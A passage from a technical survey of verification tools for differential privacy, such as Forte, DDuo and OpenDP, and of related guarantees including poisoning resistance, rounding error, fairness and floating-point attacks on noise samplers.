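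These types are correct when p and q are different variables. Suppose a program could pass the same variable x, with sensitivity 1, for both. On two neighbouring datasets, x might be 50 and 51. Adding x to itself gives 100 and 102, so the true sensitivity is now 2, but the type for q still gives x a sensitivity of 1. If the program then added Laplace noise for sensitivity 1, it would be 2ε-differentially private rather than ε-differentially private.

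Rust's compiler rejects this call before Forte's rules apply. Reading a variable twice is harmless, because the rules add the two uses. For example, if a program borrows x and adds a copy of x to it, Forte correctly derives a sensitivity of 2.

Abuah used Verus, a program that verifies proofs about Rust code, to check the counterexample and the soundness theorem for a core language of single numbers. A further theorem connects this result to Flux, which by itself establishes only facts about one run. This theorem rests on four assumptions about how Flux works.

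### A census program with ε = 2

Forte's most complete example takes a table with each person's age and income. It releases the number of people, the sum of the ages and the sum of the incomes. In simplified form, it looks like this:

```
n       = count(ages)                         // sensitivity 0
b1, b2  = split(budget)                       // ε = 1 each
a       = clamped_sum(ages, 0, 125)           // sensitivity 125
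noisy_a = laplace(a, b1, scale 125)
i       = clamped_sum(incomes, 0, 200000)     // sensitivity 200,000
noisy_i = laplace(i, b2, scale 200000)
return n, noisy_a, noisy_i
```

The function's type requires a privacy budget of at least ε = 2. Both columns describe the same people, so replacing one person can change both sums, and the privacy losses from the two sums add up. The count uses none of the privacy budget because neighbouring datasets in Forte have the same public size.

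Each noisy release has a privacy loss of exactly 1, since 125/125 and 200,000/200,000 are both 1. Rust allows a program to use the budget value only once, so the program has to split it before making two releases.

Abuah ran the program on 1,000 synthetic rows. The noisy age sum was within 157 of the true sum and the noisy income sum within 72,359, which corresponds to errors of about 0.16 years and 72 units of income in the averages. The tools rejected all four faulty versions of the program:

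- a type that requires a budget of only ε = 1.5
- a noise scale of 124 for the ages
- the same part of the budget for both releases
- the age sum released without noise.

### Forte's evaluation

The main evaluation uses functions from five families of OpenDP transformations that overwrite variables as they run. Abuah rewrote them in 131 lines of Rust, which a laptop can check in under a second. Flux found every loop statement without help except in one program, which needed two hints.

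The program that needed hints builds a tree of totals. With eight counts in the bottom layer and two branches per node, the layers above contain four, two and one totals. If one count changes by 1, one number in each of the four layers changes by 1, so the tree has sensitivity 4. OpenDP's developers worked out this constant by hand, whereas Forte derives it from the loop that builds the layers. The hints give Flux possible forms for the statement about the loop, but the solver still has to prove it.

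Abuah also made false claims about the programs to see whether the checker would reject them:

| Program | False claim | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| Clamped sum | Sensitivity 1 | Width of the interval |
| Function that adds to a total | One interval width too low | As derived from its body |
| Sum over n days | Sensitivity 99n | 100n |
| Sum of squares | Sensitivity 15,624 | 15,625 |
| Count by category | Sensitivity 1 | 2 |
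| Tree of totals | One less than the number of layers | Number of layers |
| Weekday report | Sensitivity n − 1 | n |
| Counts for a quantile | Sensitivity 0 | 1 |
| Laplace release | Noise scale 124 | 125 |
| Two releases at ε = 1 | Budget 1.999999 | 2 |

The checker rejected all ten. Two more programs failed earlier, one because it borrowed the same variable twice in a call and the other because it summed values without clamping them. These results show that the checker does precise arithmetic, since some of the claims were off by less than 0.01%. They are weaker evidence of how it handles mistakes in other people's code, because Abuah wrote the errors.

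Forte is a recent preprint, and most of its test programs re-implement OpenDP functions, so they are not the code that OpenDP's users run. None of the test programs trains a model. Forte also can't yet express the sensitivity of an average, which involves dividing by the size of the dataset, so the program has to release a noisy sum and divide afterwards.

### Two correct bounds for a quantile

A checker can derive different bounds for the same result, depending on how the programmer writes the program. One of Abuah's examples concerns quantiles, such as the median. To find one privately, OpenDP scores each candidate value by counting the rows at or below it.

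Take the candidates 20, 40 and 60, and replace a patient aged 15 with one aged 70. Each of the three counts falls by 1. In general, replacing one row moves any single count by at most 1, so a function that computes the counts directly has sensitivity 1. (Distance here is the largest change in any one count.)

The programmer could instead get the same counts by building a histogram first and then adding up its bins from left to right. Replacing the patient takes one person out of the lowest bin and puts one into the highest, so the histogram has sensitivity 2. The checker then applies a general rule that no running total changes by more than the bins' combined change, and so derives a sensitivity of 2 for the counts. The true change is never more than 1, because the loss in one bin and the gain in another cancel out, but the histogram's type doesn't include this information.

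Both bounds are valid, but the looser one reduces accuracy. Suppose the program uses the exponential mechanism with ε = 1 to choose between two candidates whose scores differ by 10. The better candidate is e⁵ ≈ 148 times as likely to be chosen as the other with sensitivity 1, but only about 12 times as likely with sensitivity 2.

Forte has no rule that improves the looser bound, so the programmer has to replace the two steps with a single trusted primitive and prove its bound separately. In this case the key lemma is only four lines long, but a developer who checks only that the program passes could easily miss the problem.

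### DDuo and tracking during the run

*DDUO* (Abuah, Silence and colleagues, 2021) describes a Python library that does the same accounting while the program runs. DDuo wraps private data in an object that also holds the data's list of sensitivities and the distance metric. Each operation updates the list. Adding 5 to a table leaves its sensitivity at 1, multiplying it by 5 raises the sensitivity to 5, and multiplying the table by itself makes the sensitivity infinite. Printing the object shows the sensitivities but hides the data.

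DDuo attaches sensitivities to values, so overwriting variables causes no difficulty. If a loop adds the number of rows to a total 20 times, the total has sensitivity 20. The programmer doesn't need to write types, and Abuah and colleagues report that DDuo can often verify nearly unchanged Python programs.

DDuo uses a single run to bound how much a program's output can differ between two neighbouring datasets. That bound could be wrong if the program branched on private data. For example, suppose a program returns the number of rows if there are exactly ten, and 10,000 times that number otherwise. With ten rows it returns 10, but with eleven it returns 110,000. Analysing only the first run would give a sensitivity of 1. DDuo avoids this by stopping with an error whenever a branch depends on private data. Runs on neighbouring datasets then follow the same path, so the sensitivities from one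 run hold for the other. Abuah and colleagues prove this for a core language in which programs can overwrite stored values.

DDuo can also enforce a privacy budget. Suppose a program has a budget of ε = 10 but tries to make 20 releases at ε = 1 each. DDuo stops it at the eleventh release, whereas a static checker such as Forte would have rejected the program before it ran. A training run with the same mistake could use hours of computing time before DDuo stopped it.

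Tracking privacy loss at run time lets the program decide how much to allow as it goes along. DDuo's main case study trains a simple classifier by gradient descent and stops when a noisy measure of accuracy no longer improves by more than 0.05. According to Abuah and colleagues, purely static checkers can't verify this kind of program. A programmer could set a maximum number of steps and have a static checker verify that version, but the reported privacy loss would cover all of those steps even if training stopped early.

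Ordinary composition rules assume that the program fixes each ε in advance. DDuo therefore uses rules that Rogers and colleagues developed for adaptive choices of ε. These rules give the same bounds as ordinary basic composition, but slightly worse bounds than ordinary advanced composition.

In the case study, DDuo reports a Rényi privacy loss of 2.40 at order 10, which is about ε = 3.7 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The program divides each noisy gradient by a noisy count of the records, which avoids the leak from dividing by the exact count. However, the published code prints the total privacy loss before it releases one more noisy accuracy figure, so the printed total doesn't include the privacy loss from that figure. A programmer has to make sure that every release happens inside the tracked part of the program.

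The slowdown depends on how the program handles its data. DDuo added 6% to the running time of the gradient descent program, 12% to a naive Bayes classifier, 15% to the query-answering algorithm MWEM and 56% to logistic regression. But adding 1 to each of a million numbers, one at a time, took 160 times as long as in plain Python because DDuo created a new object for each number. Fast array operations avoid this problem. DDuo has initial support for the libraries NumPy, Pandas and Scikit-learn. Its case studies don't include a neural network.

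Python also makes DDuo easy to bypass, since a program can inspect the wrapper object and read the private data directly. Solo, Forte and DDuo are all designed for programmers who are honest but make mistakes.

### OpenDP's run-time calculation

OpenDP calculates sensitivities at run time too, but by combining the stability maps of the transformations that make up a query rather than by following individual values through the program.

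Suppose a query clamps ages to the range 0 to 125, sums them and multiplies the sum by 3. For one replaced row, which OpenDP counts as distance 2, the combined map gives 1 · 125 · 3 = 375. This calculation uses only distances and public limits, so the program can do it before it processes any data.

OpenDP doesn't check its maps, so if the map for the sum used 124 instead of 125, it would calculate 372 and report no error. Forte can catch this kind of mistake in two steps. Abuah wrote versions of OpenDP's functions whose types include the constants, so the checker multiplies them when a program chains the functions and rejects a claim that is too low by 1. A separate proof in Verus covers the code for clamping and summing. It shows that running this code on two datasets gives results close enough to justify the constant.

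### Choosing a tool

| Tool | What the code must use | When the check happens | Gaussian noise | Cost at run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solo | Haskell, with Solo's types for private data | During compilation | Yes | None |
| Forte | Rust, with Forte's types for private data | Before the run | No | None |
| DDuo | Python, with supported operations | During the run | Yes | 6% to 56% in four case studies |
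| OpenDP | OpenDP's transformations | When the program builds the query | Yes | A short calculation per transformation |

OpenDP is probably the best choice for standard statistics. Forte best suits developers who write new transformations in Rust with Laplace noise, including OpenDP's own developers. For private training in Python, DDuo is the closest match of the four, although a long run would benefit from a check before it starts. Solo or Duet can provide that check, but only if the team rewrites the private part of the program in Haskell for Solo or in Duet's own language.

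The amount of rewriting also depends on the existing system. Cebere and colleagues write that moving an established data pipeline to a library such as OpenDP or Tumult Analytics often requires major changes. DDuo avoids much of this work when the code already uses operations that DDuo supports. For an unsupported library function, someone has to write a sensitivity rule, which could be wrong.

### Who uses these tools

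The evidence is better for libraries of reviewed components than for type checkers. Cebere and colleagues credit OpenDP and Tumult Analytics with showing that this approach works across many processes and machines, but write that many real systems still rely on custom code. They also judge, as specialists but without usage figures, that formal languages have had little practical adoption.

The papers on Solo, DDuo and Forte support their claims with programs that the tools' developers wrote. Abuah is the first author of all three and also worked on Duet and Jazz, so much of the evidence comes from one small group of researchers. The case studies show that experts can write useful programs with these tools, but they don't test whether other programmers can. This matters most for DDuo, which its developers describe as usable by non-experts. Forte dates from September 2026, so programmers have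 had almost no time to adopt it.

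## Guarantees other than privacy

The type checkers described so far bound how far apart the results of two runs of a program can be. For privacy, the two runs use neighbouring datasets. The same method can give other guarantees if there is a suitable distance and the bounds for the parts of a program combine into a bound for the whole.

| Guarantee | What differs between the two runs | What the bound limits | State of the art |
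|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to poisoning | k training records | The probability of any outcome | Existing privacy checkers |
| Stable predictions | The input to a trained model | The probability of a wrong label | Privacy checkers cover part of it, sampling the rest |
| Generalisation | One training record | The average loss on any record | Machine-checked proofs that people write |
| Rounding error | Exact or rounded arithmetic | The relative error | Prototype type checkers |
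| Accuracy of noisy results | With or without noise | The size of the error, with a stated probability | A working library |
| Average running time | Nothing, since there is only one run | The expected number of steps | A type system with a soundness theorem |
| Group fairness | The group an applicant belongs to | The gap between acceptance rates | Mostly sampling |

### Poisoned training data

People who can add or edit training records may use them to change how the model behaves. For example, a spammer could submit mislabelled emails so that a spam filter lets a certain advertisement through. Differential privacy limits this kind of attack because its bound covers every outcome, including the one the spammer wants. If the algorithm is ε-differentially private under substitution, altering one record multiplies the probability of that outcome by at most e^ε, and altering k records multiplies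 it by at most e^(kε).

Suppose ε is 0.1 and a filter trained on clean data would let the advertisement through with probability 1%. If the spammer alters five records, the factor is e^0.5 ≈ 1.65, so the probability is at most 1.65%. With 50 altered records, the factor is about 148, so the bound is 148%, which is useless. The bound exceeds 100% at 47 records, however large the dataset is.

The factor also applies to the average of any quantity that is never negative, such as an error rate. If the filter's average error rate is 4% after training on clean data, five altered records can raise it to at most 6.6%.

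Fuzz's existing type checker can also bound the effect of data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training records. Its soundness theorem, metric preservation, covers databases at any distance, so a program with a privacy loss of 0.1 per record has a loss of at most 0.1k at distance k. Fuzz counts an altered record as two changes, so altering five records gives a database at distance 10, and the probability of any outcome changes by a factor of at most e^1 ≈ 2.72. An inserted record counts as one change.

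For neural networks the bound is much weaker. Duet, the language of Near and colleagues, can check gradient descent, but its guarantees include a δ, which grows quickly with the number of changed records. Even without δ, typical values of ε are too high for a useful bound. In the earlier example of 100 training steps, one inserted record could raise a probability of 1% to about 12%, and with two inserted records the bound exceeds 100%. Real attacks may need far more records, but the theorem doesn't rule out that two are enough.

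The bound is also relative to how the same private algorithm performs on clean data. An algorithm that ignores its data and always returns the same model has ε = 0 and nobody can poison it, but its model is useless. A developer therefore has to measure separately how well the private algorithm works without an attack.

### Altered inputs at prediction time

An attacker may alter the input to a trained model instead of its training data, for example by slightly changing the pixels of a photograph so that an image classifier mislabels it. PixelDP (Lecuyer et al., 2019) applies differential privacy to this problem by treating the image as the dataset. The distance between two images measures how much their pixels differ, and the program adds noise to the image, or to an early layer of the network, before choosing a label.

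The simplest version adds Laplace noise of scale b to each pixel. If an attack's pixel changes add up to d, the probability of any label changes by a factor of at most e^(d/b). If the classifier labels a photograph correctly in 80% of noisy runs, then after an attack with d = b/2 the total probability of the wrong labels is at most 20% · 1.65 = 33%, so the right label is still the most likely.

Fuzz's rules already cover this program. They assign the noise step a privacy loss of 1/b per unit of distance, and the neural network that follows is post-processing, so the checker doesn't have to analyse its weights. But the checker can derive only the factor e^(d/b). The 80% figure depends on the weights and the photograph, and the program has to estimate it by running the classifier many times.

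PixelDP can also use Gaussian noise, which is better suited to small changes spread over many pixels. With noise of standard deviation σ and the same 80%, the classical formula for ε and δ guarantees the label only for changes of Euclidean length up to about 0.32σ, even with the best choice of δ. Randomised smoothing, which has largely replaced PixelDP, exactly compares the normal distributions of the noisy original and the noisy changed image, and guarantees the label up to 0.84σ.

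### Stability and overfitting

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data from the same source. An algorithm cannot overfit much, on average, if no single training record has a large effect on its loss. The formal condition is uniform stability. An algorithm is γ-uniformly stable if, for any two training sets that differ in one record, its loss on any record z, averaged over the algorithm's random draws, differs by at most γ.

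The link between stability and overfitting takes three steps:

1. Train on n records, choose one of them, z, and measure the loss on it. On average, this is the training loss.
2. Replace z in the training set with a new record from the same source, train again, and measure the loss on z. The model has now never seen z, so on average this is the loss on new data.
3. The two training sets differ in one record, so the two averages differ by at most γ.

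In *Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs*, Barthe, Espitau and colleagues (2017) verified a stability bound for stochastic gradient descent that Hardt and colleagues had proved by hand. The program performs ordinary training without added noise, and each step t uses one random record out of n and a learning rate of αₜ.

The proof compares two runs whose training sets differ only in record j. It assumes that both runs pick the same record number in each step, which is allowed because each run on its own still picks at random. (Pairing the draws of two runs in this way is known as a coupling.) With probability 1 − 1/n, both runs pick a record that is the same in both training sets. If the loss is convex and smooth and the learning rate is small enough, this step doesn't move the two sets of weights further apart. With probability 1/n they pick record j, and the distance between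 the weights grows by at most 2αₜL, where L limits how fast the loss can change as the weights change. The average growth per step is therefore at most 2αₜL/n. Adding up the steps and multiplying by L, to convert a distance between weights into a difference in loss, gives

γ = (2L²/n) · (α₀ + α₁ + … + α_{T−1}).

For example, training for 50,000 steps on 50,000 records with L = 1 and a learning rate of 0.01 gives γ = 0.02. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, the average loss on new data is then at most 0.02 above the training loss. The bound rises to 0.2 after 500,000 steps and to 1 after 2.5 million, where it is uninformative because two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1.

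The guarantee depends on averaging over the random draws, because an ordinary sensitivity bound would have to hold for every sequence of draws, including one that picks record j in every step. In the example, such a sequence could leave the weights 1,000 apart, whereas their average distance is at most 0.02. The program isn't differentially private, because it adds no noise.

The loss is convex for simple models such as logistic regression but not for neural networks. For non-convex losses, Barthe and colleagues verify a different bound, due to Hardt and colleagues. Its proof divides training at a chosen step. Before that step, the program has probably not picked record j, so the two runs have identical weights. After it, the learning rate must fall quickly enough to keep the weights close.

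This work uses a program logic, a set of rules for proving statements about programs, rather than a type checker. A person has to choose the coupling and state what remains true after each pass through the loop. Barthe and colleagues implemented the logic in the proof assistant EasyCrypt, which checked the proofs of their main examples. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* (2019) later proved the same bound more simply, because its rules track the average distance directly and the proof doesn't need a special rule for the two cases in each step. This makes the proof easier to automate, but a person still has to supply the statement about the loop.

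Both projects also prove convergence, meaning that the distance between two runs shrinks. Barthe and colleagues give the example of a model of an evolving population, in which N random samples determine each new generation. If the update multiplies distances by a factor c below 1, the probability of any event after T generations differs by at most N · c^T between two starting populations. With N = 1,000, c = 0.9 and T = 100, this bound is about 0.027. *A Pre-Expectation Calculus for Probabilistic Sensitivity* proves a similar result for a classical algorithm from reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error.

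### Reusing the same data

An analyst can also cause overfitting. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 possible predictors of a disease on a group of patients, keeps the ones that seem to work and measures the accuracy of a combined model on the same patients. The model will look accurate even if every predictor is worthless. Standard statistical guarantees don't cover this case because the analyst chose the final model after seeing earlier results on the same patients.

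Differential privacy helps because it limits how much the results, and therefore the analyst's choices, can depend on any one patient. If an algorithm is ε-differentially private under substitution, its loss in step 1 above is at least e^(−ε) times its loss in step 2. For losses between 0 and 1, the average gap is then at most 1 − e^(−ε), or about 0.095 at ε = 0.1. The bound covers the whole analysis, provided that the analyst accesses the data only through the private program.

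In 2017, Winograd-Cort and colleagues built Adaptive Fuzz, a typed language for such analyses. The analyst can choose each query, and its ε, after seeing the previous answers. Each query is a Fuzz program that the type checker examines before it runs, while an outer layer tracks the total privacy loss and stops the analysis when the budget runs out. Adaptive Fuzz has a working interpreter, but its types express only the privacy loss. The bound on overfitting comes from a separate theorem, and the type checker does not verify it.

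### Rounding error

A type checker can also compare a program in exact arithmetic with the same program in floating-point arithmetic. *Numerical Fuzz* (Kellison and Hsu, 2024) measures the distance between an exact value x and its approximation y as |ln(x/y)|, which nearly equals the relative error for small errors. Its language keeps Fuzz's sensitivities and adds a type, M[u], for results that rounding has moved by at most u.

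A program can compute x⁴ by squaring twice and rounding after each multiplication. Squaring doubles the distance between two numbers, because ln(x²/y²) = 2 ln(x/y). If each rounding adds an error of at most u, the first square has an error of at most u. The second squaring doubles this to 2u and rounding adds another u, so the checker derives a bound of 3u. For the common 64-bit format, rounding upwards, u is about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ and the bound is about 6.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. If x already has an error of v, the bound becomes 3u + 4v, since the program has sensitivity 4.

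Kellison and Hsu wrote a prototype checker and compared it with two existing tools, FPTaylor and Gappa, on 17 small programs. It checked each program in a few milliseconds, at least ten times faster than either tool. Its bounds were at most twice as large as Gappa's, and they hold for all positive inputs, whereas the other tools need a range for each input. On a matrix multiplication with about 520,000 operations, the checker took ten seconds and produced a bound about twice the textbook value.

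The prototype cannot handle subtraction, loops or negative numbers, so only 13 of the 129 programs in the standard benchmark collection qualified. Subtraction is a problem because it can magnify relative errors without limit. If x is 1.01 with an error of 0.1% and the program subtracts 1, the result is about 0.01 with an error of about 10%. Gradient descent subtracts in every update, so this checker cannot yet verify a training run. The bound holds only if no number becomes too large or too small for the format, although an extension of the theory covers programs that report an error in that case.

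Error bounds in types let a function set requirements for the code it calls. In Kellison's dissertation, one function needs a routine that computes 2^x with a relative error of at most 2.17 × 10⁻¹⁹. If a programmer passes it a routine whose type, M[1.11 × 10⁻¹⁶], allows a larger error, the checker rejects the call.

Kellison also describes a checker called Bean for backward error, the smallest change to the input that would make the exact program produce the computed output. Bean's bounds match the worst-case bounds in the literature. But many programs have no backward error bound. For example, a program that returns rounded values of both x² and x³ may produce a pair that no single x could give exactly.

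### The accuracy of noisy results

Private programs also introduce errors on purpose, and an analyst will want to know how large these are before using any privacy budget. *A Programming Framework for Differential Privacy with Accuracy Concentration Bounds* (2019) introduced DPella, a Haskell library that calculates error bounds from the program without running it on the data. Each bound has two numbers, α and β, such that the error is at most α with probability at least 1 − β.

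For one result with Laplace noise of scale b, the error is at most α = b · ln(1/β) with probability 1 − β. For example, if a hospital releases the total age of its patients with noise of scale 1,000, the released total is within about 3,000 of the true total with probability 95%.

Combining errors is harder. Suppose a program adds up 100 noisy counts, each with noise of scale 10. The simplest method, a union bound, finds a limit that all 100 errors meet together with probability 95%, which is 10 · ln(100/0.05) ≈ 76 for each count. The sum is then within 7,600 of the true value. This assumes that all the errors could be at their limit and point in the same direction. If the noise values are independent, they mostly cancel out, and a Chernoff bound gives

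α = √(8 · ln(2/β)) · b · √n ≈ 543

for n = 100 counts.

The Chernoff bound would be wrong if the program added the same noisy count 100 times, because the noise would not cancel out. DPella therefore tracks which noise each result depends on and uses the smaller bound only when the noise values are independent.

### Fairness

Group fairness compares how often a program accepts members of different groups. A common rule of thumb in US employment law is that one group's acceptance rate should be at least 80% of the other's. A type checker can't derive this numerical bound from the code, because the rates also depend on who applies. A program that accepts everyone with a score above 60 might accept 30% of one group and 25% of another, or equal shares of both.

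A developer could supply a statistical model of the applicants. The checker would then need to add up the probability of every kind of applicant the program accepts. This is feasible for small programs, but for a neural network the set of accepted applicants has a complicated shape, and an exact calculation quickly becomes too slow. VeriFair, a fairness verifier that Bastani and colleagues published in 2019, therefore draws random applicants from the statistical model and estimates the acceptance rates.

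Such a test can estimate both rates to within one percentage point with probability 95% if it includes about 22,000 applicants from each group, by a standard bound called Hoeffding's inequality. If the estimates are 30% and 25%, the ratio lies between 0.77 and 0.90, so it could be above or below 0.8. More samples would narrow the range, but the result would still apply only to one trained model and one population, and the developer has to repeat the test if either changes.

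Individual fairness, the principle that similar applicants should get similar decisions, fits a type checker much better because it is a sensitivity bound. If a program's acceptance probability rises by at most 0.05 for each year of experience, a checker could derive that bound from the formula for the score. The difficulty is choosing the distance between applicants. Someone has to decide how many points on a test are worth a year of experience, and whether two applicants with equal qualifications from different universities are similar. People who disagree about fairness will probably disagree about these choices, and the checker uses whatever distance it is given.

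### When a property has a type

For individual fairness, agreeing on a distance may be harder than writing the type rules. A bound on a program's average running time doesn't need a distance, because it involves only one run. *Type-Based Complexity Analysis of Probabilistic Functional Programs* (Avanzini, Dal Lago and Ghyselen, 2019) uses types to derive such bounds. Its main example is randomised quicksort, which picks a random element of a list, splits the rest into smaller and larger elements, and sorts both parts in the same way. The type of the splitting function records that every way of dividing the list is equally likely. From this, the type rules produce an inequality for the average running time, whose solution grows in proportion to n log n for a list of n elements. For a list of 1,000 different numbers, quicksort makes about 11,000 comparisons on average, compared with almost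 500,000 in the worst case. Avanzini and colleagues prove that every upper bound derived in this way is correct.

A type checker must be able to calculate the bound for a program from the bounds for its parts. Kellison points out that backward error bounds on the parts don't, in general, give a bound on the whole program. Bean avoids this problem by restricting how programs can use their variables.

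Most general theories of such types assume that the annotations can be added, multiplied and compared much like ordinary numbers. In *Arbitrary Functors as Modalities in a Linear Calculus*, Bernardy and Abel (2026) drop the rule that p(q + r) = pq + pr and find that a language without it is possible, but its syntax is considerably more complicated. A property with unusual arithmetic may therefore need its own type system, as (ε, δ)-privacy needed Duet.

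People care a great deal about whether text output is harmless, but nobody knows how to state that property in this form. A small distance between two prompts means little, since changing one word can turn an innocent question into a dangerous one. Harm also depends on the reader, as when a nurse needs to know the lethal dose of a medicine but the same answer would endanger someone in a crisis. A developer could replace "harmless" with the more precise "a certain classifier does not flag it", but any guarantee would then be only as good as the classifier. The developer would also have to estimate the probability of a flag by sampling, because no practical type rule can derive it from billions of weights.

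A checker could verify a narrower claim that compares two models. Suppose a program limits a new model so that it never gives a token (a word or part of a word) more than e^0.01 times the probability that an older, trusted model gives it in the same context. Over a reply of 500 tokens, these factors multiply to at most e^5 ≈ 148. If the old model produces a given kind of harmful 500-token reply once in a million attempts, the new one produces it at most about once in 6,700. The bound holds for every definition of harm, but someone must still choose a definition and measure how often the old model's replies meet it.

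## What a passing check leaves unproved

A passing check proves a bound only if the programmer has declared the private data correctly and the primitives, the random number generator and the checking tools all work as intended. Even then, the bound may be too weak to protect anyone. Checkers also reject some programs that are private.

### A checklist for accepted programs

Abuah lists what Forte assumes without checking, and most of that list applies to any checker of this kind. The table adds random number generation and batch sampling to the list.

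| Assumption | What to confirm | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Data sources | All private data enters the program through a declared source | The program reads incomes as ordinary numbers and publishes them exactly |
| Unit of protection | Neighbouring datasets differ in whatever needs protection | The type protects one row, but each patient has 20 rows |
| Trusted primitives | Each bound has a proof or review, and the code matches it | A sum has a stated sensitivity of 124 instead of 125 |
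| Noise sampler | It draws from the stated distribution on a real computer | Rounding makes some outputs impossible |
| Random number generator | Nobody outside can predict its output | The program uses the same seed every time |
| Batches | The data loader samples as the accounting assumes | It shuffles, but the accounting assumes Poisson sampling |
| Compiler and solver | The versions in use have no known faults that affect the check | The solver wrongly reports that an inequality always holds |
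| Budgets | One budget covers the whole program and every run of it | The program creates a second budget |

The evidence for these assumptions varies. Forte's deterministic primitives, such as clamps and sums, have machine-checked theorems, but those theorems are about mathematical functions rather than the code. Abuah relies on reading the code to confirm that each primitive computes the function in its theorem. Reading the code is feasible for a library of 313 lines, but hardly for a whole deep learning framework.

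The first row matters because Forte treats a value as private only if it comes from a special loading function. If a programmer reads a file of incomes in the ordinary way, the checker treats the incomes as public integers and accepts a program that publishes them.

The checker does not account for how often someone runs the program, so the total privacy loss can exceed the budget even when the program creates only one. A program with ε = 1 that runs every day for 30 days on the same patients' data has a total privacy loss of up to 30.

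Forte's census program takes its seed, the number that starts the random number generator, as an ordinary public argument. The argument's type allows a caller to pass 0 every time. Anyone who knows the seed can rerun the sampler, get the exact noise and subtract it from the published result. Statistical tests of the sampler wouldn't reveal this, since the noise values would still follow a Laplace distribution.

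### Laplace noise on a real computer

The privacy proof for the Laplace mechanism assumes exact real numbers. *On Significance of the Least Significant Bits For Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2012) showed that the guarantee can fail completely when the mechanism uses floating-point numbers. The paper's attack worked against all four general-purpose privacy systems then available: PINQ, Airavat, GUPT and the typed language Fuzz. The fault was in the noise, so the attack could work even when the sums in these systems had exactly the right sensitivity.

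The usual way to draw Laplace noise is to pick a random number U between 0 and 1, take its logarithm, multiply by the noise scale and choose a random sign. But a computer can pick U from only finitely many values. Python's generator, for example, returns only multiples of 2⁻⁵³. The logarithm and the multiplication then round their results, so several values of U may give the same noise, and some floating-point numbers never occur as noise.

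Gaps in the values that noise can take can reveal which dataset produced a result. Suppose a program adds noise that is always an even number, and the true count is 10 on one dataset and 11 on its neighbour. An even result must then come from the first dataset and an odd result from the second, however large the noise is.

The gaps in the last digits of floating-point Laplace noise are less regular. Mironov considers a query whose answer is 0 on D and 1 on D′, with ε = 1/3, so the noise has scale 3. Near 1.5, consecutive floating-point numbers are 2⁻⁵² apart, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶. The output 1.5 + 2 · 2⁻⁵² can occur only on D′, and 1.5 + 3 · 2⁻⁵² only on D. Either output therefore reveals which dataset was used, although the guarantee requires that the probabilities of any output on D and D′ differ by a factor of at most e^(1/3) ≈ 1.4.

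In *Are We There Yet?* (2021), Jin, McMurtry and colleagues extended the attack to Gaussian noise and to DP-SGD. Their attacker sees a noisy gradient and wants to know whether the batch contained a particular record. The attacker computes the noiseless gradient with and without the record, subtracts each from the noisy one, and checks whether the sampler could have produced the remaining noise. If only one case is possible, the attacker has the answer. Otherwise the attacker guesses. Against Meta's Opacus library, the attack succeeded up to 92.56% of the time. The library's developers have since proposed a fix.

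This attacker needs to see the noisy gradients at full precision, as a server does in federated learning, where each participant computes gradients on its own device. An attack using only the finished model would be harder. But the standard privacy proof for DP-SGD assumes that the attacker sees every noisy gradient, so the attack refutes the guarantee.

### Repairs and the timing problem

Mironov's own repair, the snapping mechanism, limits the noisy result to a fixed range and rounds it to a grid about as coarse as the noise. *Secure Random Sampling in Differential Privacy* (2021) notes that at ε = 2⁻⁵ the only possible outputs are multiples of 32. Rounding can move a count by up to 16, on top of noise that moves it by 32 on average. *PSI (Ψ)* (2016) describes a data-sharing system whose library included snapping but didn't offer it by default because the results were too inaccurate.

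Discrete noise avoids floating-point arithmetic. The program adds a random whole number to a whole-number result, using a sampler that works only with whole numbers. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (2020) gives such a sampler for a discrete version of the Gaussian distribution and reports no compromise in privacy or accuracy. *Optimal Pure Differentially Private Sparse Histograms in Deterministic Linear Time* (2025) recommends discrete noise as a solution to both the Laplace and Gaussian attacks. If the query's result is a fraction, the program must round it first and calculate the sensitivity of the rounded result, because rounding can turn a change of 0.1 into a change of 1.

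Google's libraries combine discrete sampling with rounding to a fixed grid. *Precision-based attacks and interval refining* (2022) describes several drawbacks of this approach, including that the programmer has to choose the precision in advance, the method adds a small δ, and it doesn't extend easily to the exponential mechanism. The paper's alternative, interval refining, works for a wider range of mechanisms. The program calculates an interval that contains the ideal noisy result, and narrows it until every number in the interval rounds to the same floating-point number. The output is then the ideal result, correctly rounded, and the original guarantee holds because rounding is post-processing.

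Discrete samplers can leak information through their running time. Many simulate coin tosses until the first head and use the number of tosses to set the size of the noise. Larger noise therefore takes longer to draw, so someone who times the program can estimate the noise and subtract it. Jin and colleagues recovered private information from sums protected by discrete Laplace noise, with a success rate of up to 99.65%. The attacker needs some earlier runs for comparison, but only one timing of the run under attack.

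Fuzz had some protection against timing attacks, including fixed running times for basic operations on the data. These measures don't cover a leak in the sampler. The risk is greatest for a service that answers queries while the analyst waits. For a training run on a private machine, an attacker would first need a way to time individual noise draws.

### The sparse vector technique

Type checkers reject some correct programs because they combine the bounds for a program's parts and may miss a relationship between those parts. The sparse vector technique is the best-known example. It answers a series of questions about whether a count exceeds a threshold, and stops at the first "above":

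```
noisy_T = T + laplace(2/ε)
for each count q:
    if q + laplace(4/ε) ≥ noisy_T:
        output "above" and stop
    else:
        output "below"
```

Suppose each count has sensitivity 1. By the usual rules, each noisy count has a privacy loss of 1/(4/ε) = ε/4, so the losses for 1,000 counts add up to 250ε. The true loss is at most ε, however many counts the program examines. With ε = 0.5, a checker that uses only composition would report a bound of 125 instead of 0.5.

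The proof pairs each set of random draws on one dataset with draws on the neighbouring dataset that give the same output. For example, with a threshold of 100 and ε = 0.5, the threshold noise has scale 4 and each count's noise has scale 8. In one run, the noisy threshold is 102.

| | First count | Second count | Third count |
|---|---|---|---|
| True value on D | 90 | 95 | 120 |
| Noise | +3 | +6.5 | −17.5 |
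| Noisy value on D | 93 | 101.5 | 102.5 |
| True value on D′ | 91 | 96 | 119 |
| Noisy value on D′, same noise | 94 | 102.5 | 101.5 |
| Noisy value on D′, adjusted noise | 94 | 102.5 | 103.5 |

On D the output is "below, below, above". With the same noise, the program would stop at the second count on D′. Raising the threshold noise by 1, which makes the noisy threshold 103, and the third count's noise by 2 would give the same output on D′ as on D. The noise on the first two counts doesn't have to change.

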